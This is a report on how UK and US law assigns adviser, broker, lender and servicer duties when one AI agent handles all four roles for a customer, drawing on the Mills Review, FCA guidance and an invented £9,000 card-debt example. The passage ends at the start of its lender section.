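# AI agents that act as adviser, broker, lender and servicer in one workflow: which duties apply and how the role is tracked

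## Four regulated roles in one conversation

This report covers four retail finance functions that the law regulates separately. An adviser helps a person decide what to do with their money. A broker (a credit broker, unless the text says "securities broker") introduces a borrower to lenders or helps arrange the loan. A lender supplies the money and sets the terms. A servicer then runs the loan by taking payments, answering queries and dealing with missed payments. An AI agent can perform all four functions for one customer, and each has its own legal duties.

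Customers have usually dealt with these roles separately, through different staff, forms or companies, and legislators in the United Kingdom and the United States wrote most of the rules with that separation in mind. An AI agent can move from one role to the next in a conversation with no visible break.

### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a language model that plans steps and acts through software tools. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the board of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), defines an agent somewhat more broadly, as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals.

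The language model only produces text. Developers put instructions before the conversation, for example that the model works inside a bank's app and must not discuss tax. Ordinary software connects the model to tools, such as a credit check, a product search, an application form or a payment system. When the model writes a request to use a tool (a tool call), the software runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes a reply to the customer or another request, and the loop continues until the task ends. The model's memory is whatever the software stores and feeds back in, such as the conversation so far or account notes from months earlier.

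A chatbot needs tools to apply for a loan rather than just discuss it. In *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, Han (2026) notes that if a credit agent only summarises an applicant's file, a human reviewer still makes the lending decision, but if it has the authority to refuse the loan, the institution must later explain and defend what it did. Han sorts such authority into four levels: assist, recommend, act with approval and act autonomously. In lending, these correspond to retrieving credit data, recommending terms, issuing approved terms, and approving, denying or pricing a loan unaided. In wealth management, they range from finding information to rebalancing a portfolio unaided.

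A firm can therefore learn more about an agent from its permissions than from its fluency. In *Agentic AI tests client trust for RIAs as Schwab urges guardrails* (Burton, 2026), Lisa Salvi of Schwab Advisor Services, which supports independent US investment advisers, says a firm should first establish whether the agent can read, write or delete data.

### Why finance separates the roles

The four roles differ in how they earn money and in what they know about the customer.

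| Role | Usual source of income | What it tends to know |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Fees from the client, sometimes commission | The client's whole financial position, plans and worries |
| Broker | Often commission from the lender | Which lenders are likely to accept the customer, and on what terms |
| Lender | Interest and charges | The customer's credit file, and its own costs and acceptance thresholds |
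| Servicer | A fee from the lender, or part of the lender's own business | The payment record and signs of hardship |

A broker who is paid commission only when a loan completes has a reason to want the customer to borrow. A lender earns more from a higher rate, as long as the customer accepts it and repays. That is not improper, and most people expect a lender to want to lend, but problems start when a customer mistakes a lender's sales pitch for an adviser's judgement.

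Mills sees similar pressures in AI interfaces. A bank with an AI assistant in its own app may have less incentive to send customers to a competitor than the provider of an independent agent would. Comparison services also have commercial arrangements, and paid placement can affect what a customer sees. A conversational answer, unlike a list of products, may not show which providers it covers.

Whether a piece of information helps or harms the customer also depends on the role in which the agent uses it, and for what purpose. If a customer mentions that their employer is planning redundancies, an adviser would count that against taking on new debt. A lender might refuse the loan or charge more for it, and a servicer might offer help before the first missed payment.

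Lawyers use "capacity" for the role in which a firm is acting towards a customer at a given moment. A firm that advises someone in March and lends to them in April has acted in two capacities, even if the customer used one app for both. A role switch is a change of capacity within a single interaction, whether or not anyone announces it. Role switches matter because some capacities carry a fiduciary duty, a duty of loyalty that requires the firm to act for the client and not to profit or take on conflicting interests without the client's informed consent. Advisers commonly owe this duty, but lenders ordinarily have only other duties.

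### Who holds the licence

The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need a financial licence and those that do not. UK firms get permission from the FCA for particular activities. Mills notes that the FCA can regulate those activities whoever performs them, whether a technology company or "even a dentist". In the United States, federal and state authorities share licensing and supervision. Both countries have legal tests for which activity is taking place.

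For now, the duties fall on the firm, meaning the company that deploys the AI agent and holds, or should hold, the licence for what the agent does. The agent itself holds no licence. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has confirmed that AI systems have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute one. Mills records some continuing debate about whether that should change. Mills also says firms stay responsible for their services when they use third-party models or tools.

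Lawyers use "agent" for a person or firm that represents another. Below, "legal agent" has that meaning, and "agent" alone means the software.

Individuals are also accountable for the software. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a firm allocates each key area of its business to a named manager, who must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches there. Mills expects this to work well when AI recommends and a person decides. It is harder to apply when an AI system acts continuously within preset limits and people only monitor the results, because the manager is still accountable but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

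The House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain in detail by the end of 2026 what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI, and what the FCA expects of senior managers (BusinessWorld, *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*). The committee made the request in a January report and published the replies from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

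### An invented example

In this invented case, a UK customer owes £9,000 on credit cards and holds £12,000 in an investment account. The customer uses one firm's app, the firm has its own lending arm, and an AI agent handles everything.

1. The customer asks what to do about the card debt. The agent discusses selling investments or borrowing to repay the cards.
2. The customer leans towards borrowing. The agent compares lenders and submits an application.
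3. The agent approves and prices a loan from the firm's own lending arm.
4. Months later the customer writes that they are going to miss a payment, and the agent answers.

The agent appears to act as adviser, then broker, then lender, then servicer, but the advice determines whether the other three roles arise. If the customer sells £9,000 of investments and clears the cards, about £3,000 stays in the account, before any tax or selling costs, and there is no loan to arrange, price or collect. The firm therefore has a financial interest in how the first discussion goes, which the customer may not be thinking about.

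Real conversations are also less orderly than a numbered list. "What would a loan cost me?" could be a request for advice, a request to search the market or the start of an application to one lender. Customers also return to earlier questions, so at step 4 this one might ask whether to sell the investments after all. That sounds like a request for advice, but the firm is now also waiting to be repaid.

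### What agents already do

Firms now use agents for parts of this sequence, mostly those that require the least authority. The broadest recent evidence for the UK is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

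Most of those agents support human decisions. About 46% of the firms had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement.

Step 4 of the example is closest to current practice. In the survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to. That category covers far more than missed payments, so these figures are upper limits for this kind of use among the firms surveyed. Step 3 is rarer. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive actions such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. The respondents included insurers and investment firms, many of which make no consumer loans, so the share among lenders alone could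 be higher.

Automated lending decisions are much older than AI agents, though, and Mills observes that adding AI to an already automated loan assessment hardly changes the human role. An agent at step 3 might only call the lender's existing scoring system and pass on the result, but the customer would still see the loan as granted by the same agent that discussed their investments. Han describes agents that retrieve an applicant's file, price the risk and issue credit terms, but does not say how many lenders use them.

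Some of the evidence for the first two steps comes from customers. For the Mills Review, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults. Among those who had shopped for or used debt advice in the past year, 45% had used AI to help. That figure is imprecise because the group was only about 100 people, or 2% of the sample. The share using AI was 34% for investing and 11% for loans and credit other than cards, mortgages and motor finance. Much of this help comes from general-purpose chatbots, which 16% of UK adults, about 9 million people, use for financial questions. Some licensed firms have also built apps that run inside ChatGPT, which brings their products closer to the chat.

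Professional advisers are moving more slowly. In late November 2026, Burton described US advisers going from AI note-takers to agents that act, with Salvi urging them to have a person review every use and generally not to start with client data. Han names JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard among the institutions deploying multi-agent systems for wealth management and agent-initiated purchases.

Robinhood, IG, eToro and ThinkMarkets instead let customers connect agents of their own choosing to trading accounts, according to *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026). Robinhood's version drew at least 50,000 customers in about a month, out of some 14 million active users. A company spokesperson told Adoni that customers are "solely responsible" for how those agents are built and what they do. That position depends on the customer having chosen and configured the agent. The customer in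 the invented example did neither, because the agent belongs to the firm.

None of this shows one agent taking one customer through all four steps, but the parts exist separately and firms have commercial reasons to join them. Mills expects customers to start by asking an application for information and, over time, to have it compare options, recommend a course of action and complete steps within limits they have set. The review also warns that legal tests designed for "discrete roles" may work less well once such interactions become continuous and blended.

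The basic design of an agent also doesn't record which regulated role is active. A developer can name a role in the instructions, but a question about selling shares and a message about a missed payment both reach the model as text, possibly in the same thread. The case of the customer with £9,000 of card debt therefore raises a legal question about which duties the firm owes at each step, and an engineering question about how the system can keep track of which step it is in.

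## How the law decides which role is being performed

A firm's duties at each step depend on which regulated activity it is carrying on. UK and US law both use activity tests, which assign a role by what a business does, regardless of what it calls itself. A firm can therefore become an adviser or a broker without intending to. In the UK, a company that carries on a regulated activity without authorisation or an exemption commits a crime, and its customers can often get out of agreements they made with it. An authorised firm that acts outside its permissions is also in breach, and this can be a crime too if the activity concerns consumer credit.

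### The three-part UK test

Under section 22 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an activity is regulated if it meets three conditions. It must be of a kind listed in the Treasury's Regulated Activities Order 2001, such as advising or arranging. It must relate to a product listed there, such as a share or a credit agreement. The business must carry it on "by way of business", which Mills explains as continuously and for commercial purposes. The FCA publishes its reading of the Order in its Perimeter Guidance, which does not bind the courts.

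The product condition can decide a case by itself. A company needs authorisation to advise people to buy a particular share fund, but not to advise them to move cash into an ordinary savings account, because the advising activity does not cover ordinary deposits. The list of products also changes. Law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the FCA's 2026 perimeter report lists "buy now, pay later" credit among the products about to come under FCA oversight.

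Whether an activity is carried on "by way of business" is a matter of judgement. The FCA considers how continuous the activity is, whether it has a commercial element, how large it is, and how it compares in size with the firm's other activities. A firm that runs an AI agent for its own financial customers will rarely be able to argue that it doesn't meet this condition. The condition is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot that is sold by subscription and answers questions about money among millions of others.

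### The activities behind the four roles

Under article 53 of the Order, advising on investments means advising an investor on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Under the FCA's guidance, advice requires an element of opinion, in effect a recommendation about what to do, whereas information consists of facts and figures. The guidance also lists interactive software among the ways to give advice, so a firm's advice still counts as advice when an AI agent delivers it.

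Most authorised firms face a narrower version of this test. Since 2018 they have needed permission to advise only if they make a personal recommendation, meaning advice on a particular product that they present as suitable for the customer or base on the customer's circumstances. The wider version still applies to companies with no authorisation, so their opinion on the merits of a particular fund can count as regulated advice even if it takes no account of the customer's circumstances.

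Debt counselling is a separate activity that covers advice to a borrower about paying off a debt under a credit agreement. In the invented example, the customer first asks what to do about £9,000 of card debt, so the firm could be debt counselling before anyone mentions a fund. The definition also covers advice to repay the cards with a new loan. A firm with permission only to advise on investments would need a separate permission for debt counselling.

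Arranging covers practical steps that bring about someone's purchase or sale of an investment. It excludes arrangements that would not bring about the deal, and just giving two parties a means to communicate. In *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions* (2021), an unlicensed introducer had persuaded a man to move his pension and put the money into storage units. The pension was a regulated investment, though the units were not. The Court of Appeal held that the introducer had both advised and arranged, because it had recommended the transfer and handled much of the paperwork. An AI agent that fills in forms through tool calls is doing similar work.

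For loans, the equivalent activity is credit broking. A business is a broker if it introduces a would-be borrower to a lender, even if nobody pays for the introduction. It is also a broker if, for a fee, it presents or offers a credit agreement, helps with the preparatory work or signs the agreement for the lender. Advising on a mortgage is a separate activity, but recommending one unsecured loan over another is not.

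Under the Order, a lender that presents its own loans is not credit broking. The firm in the example can therefore offer a loan without being a broker if it makes the loan itself. But if its "lending arm" is a separate company in the same group, sending the customer there can be broking, even though the customer never leaves the app.

Under the Order, lending includes both entering into a regulated credit agreement as lender and exercising the lender's rights and duties under it, or having the right to do so. The second part matters once the loan is running. A separate company that runs loans for a lender carries on debt administration, or debt collecting if it takes steps to get a debt paid. A lender that services its own loans is excluded from both of these activities. Its lending activity covers the work, so it doesn't need a servicer's permission.

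The same exclusion lets a lender discuss repayment of its own loan without becoming a debt counsellor. It does not cover the customer's debts to other companies. If the customer misses a payment and the agent suggests paying the lender first and a card company later, the advice about the card debt is outside the exclusion.

### Guidance, targeted support and personal recommendations

Until April 2026, a UK firm discussing investments had two main choices, general guidance or regulated advice. Guidance can explain a product or narrow the options without recommending one to the individual. In *Agentic AI, financial advice and the regulatory boundary*, Davies gives an AI explaining an ISA (a tax-free savings or investment account) as an example of information.

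Targeted support now sits between the two. Freeths' *Targeted support and the advice gap* dates the regime from 6 April 2026 and describes it as open only to firms with the relevant permission. Under the FCA definition, a firm uses information about an individual to place them in a group with similar characteristics or circumstances, then makes them a recommendation. CMS's *Targeted support* describes these recommendations as one-off, "ready-made suggestions" that do not need a comprehensive individual assessment.

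Targeted support contains a recommendation but does not count as advising on investments, because the Treasury made it a new, separate activity in article 55A of the Order (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The usual suitability rules therefore do not apply, and the law firm A&O Shearman describes a special version that replaces them. According to the firm, targeted support cannot cover pension consolidation, a particular annuity, or investments such as unlisted securities and qualifying cryptoassets.

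Three possible replies about the same £12,000 show the difference:

- "Share funds can fall in value, so people usually hold them for at least five years." This is guidance.
- "For people with spare cash, no costly debt and at least five years to invest, we suggest our balanced fund." This could be targeted support, if the firm has defined the group beforehand and has checked that the customer belongs to it.
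- "Since your employer is cutting jobs, I'd move half of your share fund into the cash fund." This is a personal recommendation.

The customer in the example has costly debt, so the suggestion in the middle should never reach them. Unlike a form with fixed wording, a language model could also add a friendly remark about the customer's job, making a suggestion the firm had approved for a group seem like a recommendation based on their own circumstances.

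Targeted support also covers only pensions and investments, so it does not permit a firm to provide debt counselling. In 2026 the FCA consulted on simpler forms of individual advice, such as advice for a client with a single lump sum to invest, and said it still had to update its perimeter guidance.

### Six things the agent might write

The table applies the UK tests to the invented customer. In this example, the firm makes its own loans and other companies issued the credit cards.

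| What the agent writes | Tool call | What comes into play |
|---|---|---|
| "Your cards cost you about £180 a month in interest." | Reads account data | Information only |
| "On your income, I'd sell £9,000 of your global share fund and clear the cards." | None | Adviser: a personal recommendation and debt counselling |
| "I've placed the sale." | Sends a trading order | Arranging the sale, or dealing for the customer |
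| "Three other lenders would probably accept you. I've sent your details to the cheapest." | Searches lenders, submits an application | Broker |
| "We can lend you £9,000 at 11%. Sign here to accept." | Runs a credit decision, creates an agreement | Lender, once the parties enter the agreement |
| "Pay half in August and we'll add the rest to the end." | Changes the payment schedule | Servicer, under the firm's lending permission |

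The agent can recommend selling the fund without making a tool call. The legal character of the recommendation depends on its wording. "On your income" ties it to the customer's circumstances, "I'd sell" gives an opinion, and "your global share fund" identifies a particular investment. "Some people sell investments to clear expensive debt" would probably still be guidance as far as the investment is concerned. Software that monitors only the agent's tool calls would not detect the difference between those sentences.

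An agent can also act as a broker through a tool call alone, without writing anything. Suppose it sends the customer's details to several lenders to find out which would accept the customer. If the firm passes on those details with a view to a loan, it may already have made an introduction, and a reviewer who read only the chat would not see it.

A firm's role in a loan offer can depend on facts outside the conversation. "We can lend you £9,000" is a lender's offer if "we" means the company that runs the app. If "we" means a sister company, the company that runs the app may be acting as a broker. Neither the agent nor the customer can tell which is the case from the words alone.

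A role does not end when the next one starts. If the customer asks again about selling investments after being offered a half payment in August, an agent that answers "Yes, I'd sell the rest of the fund" is making another personal recommendation.

### The tests in the United States

US law divides the same conversation among more statutes than UK law does. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or about buying and selling them. The recommendation to sell the fund meets the subject-matter part of that definition, but advice on clearing a credit card does not, because card debt is not a security. Many states license debt-management businesses, but no general federal licence matches UK debt counselling.

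The Act generally excludes banks. It also excludes a securities broker whose advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business, if the broker receives no special compensation for the advice. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, interpreted "solely incidental" as advice given in connection with, and reasonably related to, the primary business of carrying out securities transactions. The exclusion does not depend on how often the broker gives advice or how important that advice is.

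On that reading, a brokerage app that charged only its ordinary commission could let its agent recommend selling the fund without becoming an investment adviser. It would lose the exclusion if it charged separately for the recommendation, or if it gave the agent unlimited discretion to trade, which the SEC does not regard as incidental. A recommendation to keep the fund and borrow instead is harder to classify, because its main purpose may be to produce a loan rather than a securities transaction.

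Publishers also have an exclusion, which the Supreme Court applied in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985) to investment newsletters that gave all their readers the same impersonal commentary. A chatbot that answers a general question the same way for everyone somewhat resembles such a newsletter, but the resemblance weakens when its answers draw on a user's income, debts and holdings.

Another test applies when the agent carries out the sale. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as someone in the business of effecting securities transactions for the account of others. Courts and the SEC look at facts such as whether the person earns a commission on each trade, handles customers' money or takes part in the order. A tool that sends orders for customers is much closer to that definition than one that only displays prices.

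No single federal licence covers brokers of unsecured consumer loans, so the requirements depend on the state. California, for example, licenses both lenders and brokers under its Financing Law. Mortgages have two federal tests, and the differences between them matter for software. The SAFE Act of 2008 defines a loan originator as an individual who takes a residential mortgage application and offers or negotiates terms for gain. Under Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, a loan originator can also be a company, and performing any one of several activities for compensation, such as helping a consumer apply, can be enough.

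The SAFE Act defines a loan originator as an individual, so the definition fits poorly when an AI agent does the work and no person takes part. The firm can still be an originator under Regulation Z, and state law may require it to hold a company licence. The transaction is therefore still partly regulated, and the gap is mainly in individual licensing, which includes training and background checks.

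Under Regulation Z, the lender is whoever regularly extends consumer credit and is the first company to which the borrower owes the debt. The rules for servicing depend on the type of loan. Under the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act, a mortgage servicer is whoever is responsible for receiving the borrower's scheduled payments and passing them on, including a lender that services its own loan. That Act does not cover the example's unsecured loan. The main federal statute on debt collection mainly covers third parties that take on debts already in default, and excludes a lender collecting in its own name. The firm's agent could therefore discuss a missed payment without triggering either statute, though other federal and state consumer laws would still apply.

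### Where Mills expects strain

The Mills Review tested five parts of the UK framework against five levels of AI autonomy. It defines each level by what the person still does. An operator uses AI as a tool, for example to summarise product terms. A collaborator works with the AI, for example to refine a comparison of savings accounts. A consultant gives preferences when asked while the AI leads, for example in building a plan for switching accounts. An approver authorises key steps that the AI has prepared, such as an application. An observer monitors an AI that acts continuously within agreed limits.

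The table summarizes Mills's assessment. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Operational resilience means keeping important services running through failures.

| Regime | Operator | Collaborator | Consultant | Approver | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory perimeter | Works | More complex | Emerging pressure | Pressure | Possible mismatch |
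| Advice-guidance boundary | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure | Possible avoidance of the rules |
| Consumer Duty | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure |
| Senior Managers Regime | Works | Works | Works | More complex | Pressure |
| Operational resilience | More complex | More complex | More complex | Pressure | Possible system-wide failure |

These entries are judgements informed by 140 written submissions and many meetings, not measurements. They suggest that it becomes difficult to decide who is regulated before it becomes difficult to hold a regulated firm to account. Mills expects influence to build up outside the regulatory perimeter as soon as AI begins to compare and rank options, well before it can act alone.

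The scale measures delegation and cannot identify a role. An agent that makes a personal recommendation and leaves the decision to the customer is only at the consultant level, but the firm is already an adviser. An agent that sends payment reminders all year without anyone approving them is at the observer level, and its role is easy to recognise as servicing. A firm needs to know both the agent's level of autonomy and the activity it is performing.

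Mills expects commercial models to cause part of the difficulty. Subscription tiers, referral arrangements, paid placement and preferential routing could create something that works like regulated activity outside the perimeter before oversight adapts. The review warns about tests built for discrete roles in this context. A referral fee, for instance, may turn a helpful comparison into broking even though the customer would see the same answer.

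The review therefore recommended that the FCA examine general-purpose language models outside the perimeter within three to six months (October 2026 to January 2027). The questions include how the advice-guidance boundary operates in conversation, how "by way of business" applies to general-purpose tools, and how the rules on arranging and financial promotions apply in a continuous journey. The FCA could then amend its guidance, recommend a new boundary to the government or make no change. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* notes that the FCA's board will decide whether to adopt the recommendations.

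### The FCA's November 2026 expectations

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 24 November, sets expectations for licensed firms, technology providers and social media platforms. It followed the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a 30 October statement in which the competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators outlined how existing law applies to personal AI agents.

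Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond providing information and start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. Companies must work out which of those activities need authorisation. The FCA lists payment services, financial promotions, authorised information services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need it.

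Calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) restates the activity test: "Parliament sets the boundary, not branding." The FCA accepts that the test can be difficult to apply when a language model relies on personalised context, as with the remark about the customer's job.

Stan draws the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting. That works well for payments and loan applications, but it would mislead a firm about advice, since a personal recommendation is a regulated activity even if the customer does not act on it. The FCA's own list is the safer guide because it includes advice separately.

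A product's legal position can also change after launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes an application that at first only presents financial information and later gains functions that bring it inside the regulatory perimeter. For an agent, adding one tool could be enough. A firm that connects a budgeting assistant to a lender's application system could become a broker without changing the model or its instructions. The FCA plans to assess agentic services continuously, including how they change.

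According to Albu, the FCA also wants AI companies to use consistent disclaimers about how far people can rely on a model's financial answers, and to back them with operational safeguards. A disclaimer may help a customer understand a service, but under an activity test it cannot turn a personal recommendation into guidance. For example, "This is not financial advice, but on your income I'd sell the fund" still recommends a particular sale based on the customer's circumstances.

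These expectations apply the existing boundary without changing it. Albu reports no findings from the perimeter review that Mills proposed. The FCA's next announced step is an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, policymakers and technology providers. Stan reports no date for it.

### Whether the existing tests are enough

The case for keeping the present tests is that they already apply to any technology. Mills calls the activity-based foundation "broadly sound", and respondents to the review asked for clarity about the current framework rather than a different one. New rules written around today's agents could also become outdated quickly, whereas "introducing a borrower to a lender" describes the same act in a branch, on a website or in a chat.

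The opposing case is that a general-purpose chatbot can steer someone towards a loan or away from a pension without clearly carrying on a regulated activity. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on 14 July, describes outputs that resemble personalised advice but do not meet standards on suitability, explainability or accountability, and leave consumers without redress if the results are poor. It also describes people getting budgeting and investment tips from general-purpose tools when their own banks do not offer them equivalent features. Like Mills, the plan recommends an FCA review, and it deliberately leaves the form of any new framework open.

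A third position is that the tests may already cover some chatbots. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, challenges the FCA's published view that people who use general-purpose language models are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett, a lawyer, tested this view by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. Article 53 gives the challenge some support, because the wider definition of advice, which does not require a personal recommendation, applies to companies without authorisation. A model's maker could still argue that it does not give investment advice by way of business. If Fatchett is right, the remedy is enforcement or clearer guidance, and Parliament need not change the law.

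Much of this dispute concerns companies outside the regulatory perimeter. The firm in the invented example is inside it, and the existing tests are adequate to establish that its advising, broking and lending are regulated. They are less helpful for establishing when each activity begins. The firm has to know which message first contained an opinion about the fund and which tool call first introduced the customer to a lender, because its duties can change at those points. Clearer guidance on conversational services would help with this more than a wider perimeter would.

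A test based on influence would be hard to define, because newspapers, online forums and relatives all influence financial decisions. Both countries already accommodate general publications that comment on investments. The test would need another feature to separate a chatbot from a newspaper, such as personalisation, payment for referrals or the power to act. Personalisation and referral payments already matter under existing law, and the power to act usually involves arranging, broking or payment services.

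The government's plan also proposes a more modest measure, voluntary standard wording for companies to help consumers tell regulated AI services from unregulated ones. This could help someone who moves from ChatGPT to a bank's app. It would help the customer with £9,000 of card debt less, because they deal with a regulated firm throughout and need to know whether the current message comes from an adviser or a lender.

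## What each role requires

A lender can truthfully offer a customer £9,000 at 11% and leave the decision to them, but an adviser who mentioned the same loan would also have to consider whether the customer should borrow at all.

In the UK, the FCA Handbook contains most of the detail of these duties and combines binding rules with guidance on following them. US duties come from several statutes and regulations and depend more on the product. The table shows the main duty in each role and how long it lasts.

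| Role | Whose interest comes first | Main duty | Begins | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, UK | The client's | Recommend only what is suitable | Before the recommendation | After one-off advice; reviews continue in an ongoing service |
| Adviser, US | The client's | Care and loyalty | When the person becomes a client | With the agreed relationship |
| Securities broker, US | The customer's, for each recommendation | Recommend in the customer's best interest | With the recommendation | After it, unless the broker agreed to monitor |
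| Credit broker, UK | No general rule puts the customer first | Disclose status, links to lenders and commission | In advertising, before any introduction | Mostly when the customer signs |
| Credit broker, US | Depends on the state and product | No discrimination; state licensing and fee rules | With the first contact | Depends on the state |
| Lender, UK | The lender's, within limits | Check that the customer can afford the loan | Before the agreement | With the last payment |
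| Lender, US | The lender's, within limits | No discrimination; reasons for refusal | With an inquiry or application | With the last payment |
| Servicer, UK | The lender's, within limits | Forbearance | When the customer signals trouble | When the customer clears the debt |
| Servicer, US | The loan owner's, within limits | For mortgages, correct errors and offer help with arrears | When servicing starts | On repayment or transfer |

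### Adviser

A UK investment adviser must act in the client's best interests and may recommend only what suits that client. Under the FCA's *COBS 9A.2 Assessing suitability*, which covers most advice on shares and funds, the firm must find out about the client's investment knowledge and experience, objectives, and finances, including income, assets, regular commitments and ability to bear losses. An agent therefore could not properly recommend selling or keeping the share fund without knowing about the £9,000 of card debt.

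A firm must not make a recommendation if it lacks the necessary information or if nothing available is suitable. A customer who won't discuss their income can still ask the firm to sell the fund, but that is a different service, and the firm should get written confirmation of the instruction. The firm can rely on what customers tell it unless it knows, or ought to know, that the information is plainly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete. A firm whose agent can read the customer's account data will find it harder to claim it did not know than a firm that has only the customer's answers on a form.

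The FCA also says that when an investment is linked to a loan, even indirectly, the firm should consider whether the overall transaction is suitable. A recommendation to keep the fund and borrow to clear the cards would therefore have to be suitable with the cost of the loan included.

Advice on the cards themselves is debt counselling, which has its own rules in the FCA's consumer credit sourcebook. The firm must have regard to the customer's best interests, give advice appropriate to their circumstances and base it on a sufficiently full assessment of their finances. The two sets of questions overlap, so an agent could ask most of them once, but the firm must meet both standards.

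The FCA published final rules on 2 December 2026 that will make it easier to give narrower investment advice, and most of them take effect on 2 June 2027. Wraight (2026), in *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*, describes limited scope advice as a personal recommendation on a specific decision, without a full review of the person's finances. The firm should still consider any information relevant to that decision. Card debt that costs £180 a month is surely relevant to whether someone should keep £12,000 invested, so the agent could not ignore it even if asked only about the fund.

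The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' complaints, has said it would generally not consider a limited service unfair if the firm explained the limits clearly and followed the FCA's rules. The agent's opening explanation is therefore important evidence if a customer later complains that the advice left something out.

How long the duty lasts depends on the service. Firms that provide ongoing advice must currently reassess suitability at least once a year, according to Regulatory and Compliance (2026). Wraight reports that under the new rules, these firms will decide how often to reassess based on the client's needs, characteristics and objectives. One-off advice does not require these periodic reviews.

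US investment advisers owe their clients fiduciary duties of care and loyalty. Under the SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019), care begins with a reasonable inquiry into a retail client's financial situation, experience, sophistication and goals. The adviser must then reasonably believe that the advice is in the client's best interest, and must investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. The adviser need not recommend the cheapest product, and choosing a product on cost alone would not satisfy the duty.

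The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to eliminate conflicts of interest or obtain the client's informed consent to them, and to disclose the capacity in which it is acting.

An adviser and client can agree on a narrow service, but the client cannot waive the fiduciary duty altogether. A statement in an app's terms that the firm "will not act as a fiduciary" would be inconsistent with the Investment Advisers Act. The SEC applies the same rules to automated advisers.

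The agreed service also determines how much follow-up the adviser must provide. An adviser who charges a regular fee based on the account's value has a relatively extensive duty to monitor it. One who provides a single financial plan for a one-time fee probably has no duty to monitor unless the parties agreed otherwise. In an ongoing relationship, an adviser who learns that a client has retired or married may have to ask new questions.

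### Securities broker

Regulation Best Interest has applied to US securities brokers since June 2020. It covers recommendations to retail customers about securities transactions or investment strategies. The broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation and not put its own interest ahead of the customer's. It must also disclose the main terms of the relationship, use reasonable care, and have written policies for conflicts of interest and compliance. Reasonable care includes understanding the investment and having grounds to believe it is in that customer's best interest.

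When a broker makes a recommendation, its duties are close to an adviser's, but they can differ afterwards. If a brokerage app's agent recommends a fund on Monday and the customer's circumstances change on Friday, the broker ordinarily has no duty to revisit the recommendation unless it agreed to monitor the account. An adviser with an ongoing mandate might have to revisit it. UK law has no direct equivalent of this split, because the suitability rules apply to a personal recommendation whichever type of firm makes it.

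### Credit broker

A UK credit broker's duties mostly concern what the customer knows. According to the FCA's *Credit broking firms*, brokers must make clear the extent of their powers, the nature of their service and any links to lenders. The FCA's *CONC 2 : Conduct of business standards* (2019) also bars them from trading under a name likely to mislead customers about their status. A loan assistant branded "Your Independent Adviser" could break that rule if it searched only lenders that paid the firm.

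The rules on commission are stricter. The FCA's *CONC 4.5 Commissions* requires a broker to prominently disclose the existence and nature of any commission that could affect its impartiality or the customer's decision, and to explain just as prominently how the commission may affect what the customer pays. If lenders pay different amounts, the disclosure may be in general terms, as long as the customer can understand the effect. The broker has to give the amount, or a likely amount, only if the customer asks.

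The disclosure is due "in good time" before the customer enters the agreement. If an agent took a customer from first question to signature in three minutes, a disclosure just above the signature button would leave little time to act on it. It is safer to disclose when the agent presents the comparison, because the customer can still discount a recommendation or look elsewhere.

A broker that charges its own fee needs the customer's written agreement to it. Under the FCA's *CONC 4 : Pre-contractual requirements* (2017), each broker in a chain has to give a separate notice and obtain a separate confirmation. The same guidance tells firms to build websites so that customers cannot enter payment details before confirming. For an agent, the equivalent would be a payment tool that stays unavailable until the software records the confirmation.

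UK brokers must also obtain a customer's consent before passing their details to a third party, and take reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that a product they want to recommend is "not unsuitable". This standard is weaker than an adviser's because the broker has to screen out loans that would be wrong for the customer but need not show that borrowing is better than selling investments. Broking does not automatically create a fiduciary duty either. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who arranged finance for their customers did not owe them one.

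In the United States, many states regulate businesses that charge for help in obtaining credit, often by requiring a written contract and a right to cancel. The main federal duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, whose ban on discrimination covers anyone who regularly refers applicants to lenders or chooses lenders for them. A firm that makes no loans is therefore covered if its agent matches customers with lenders.

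### Lender

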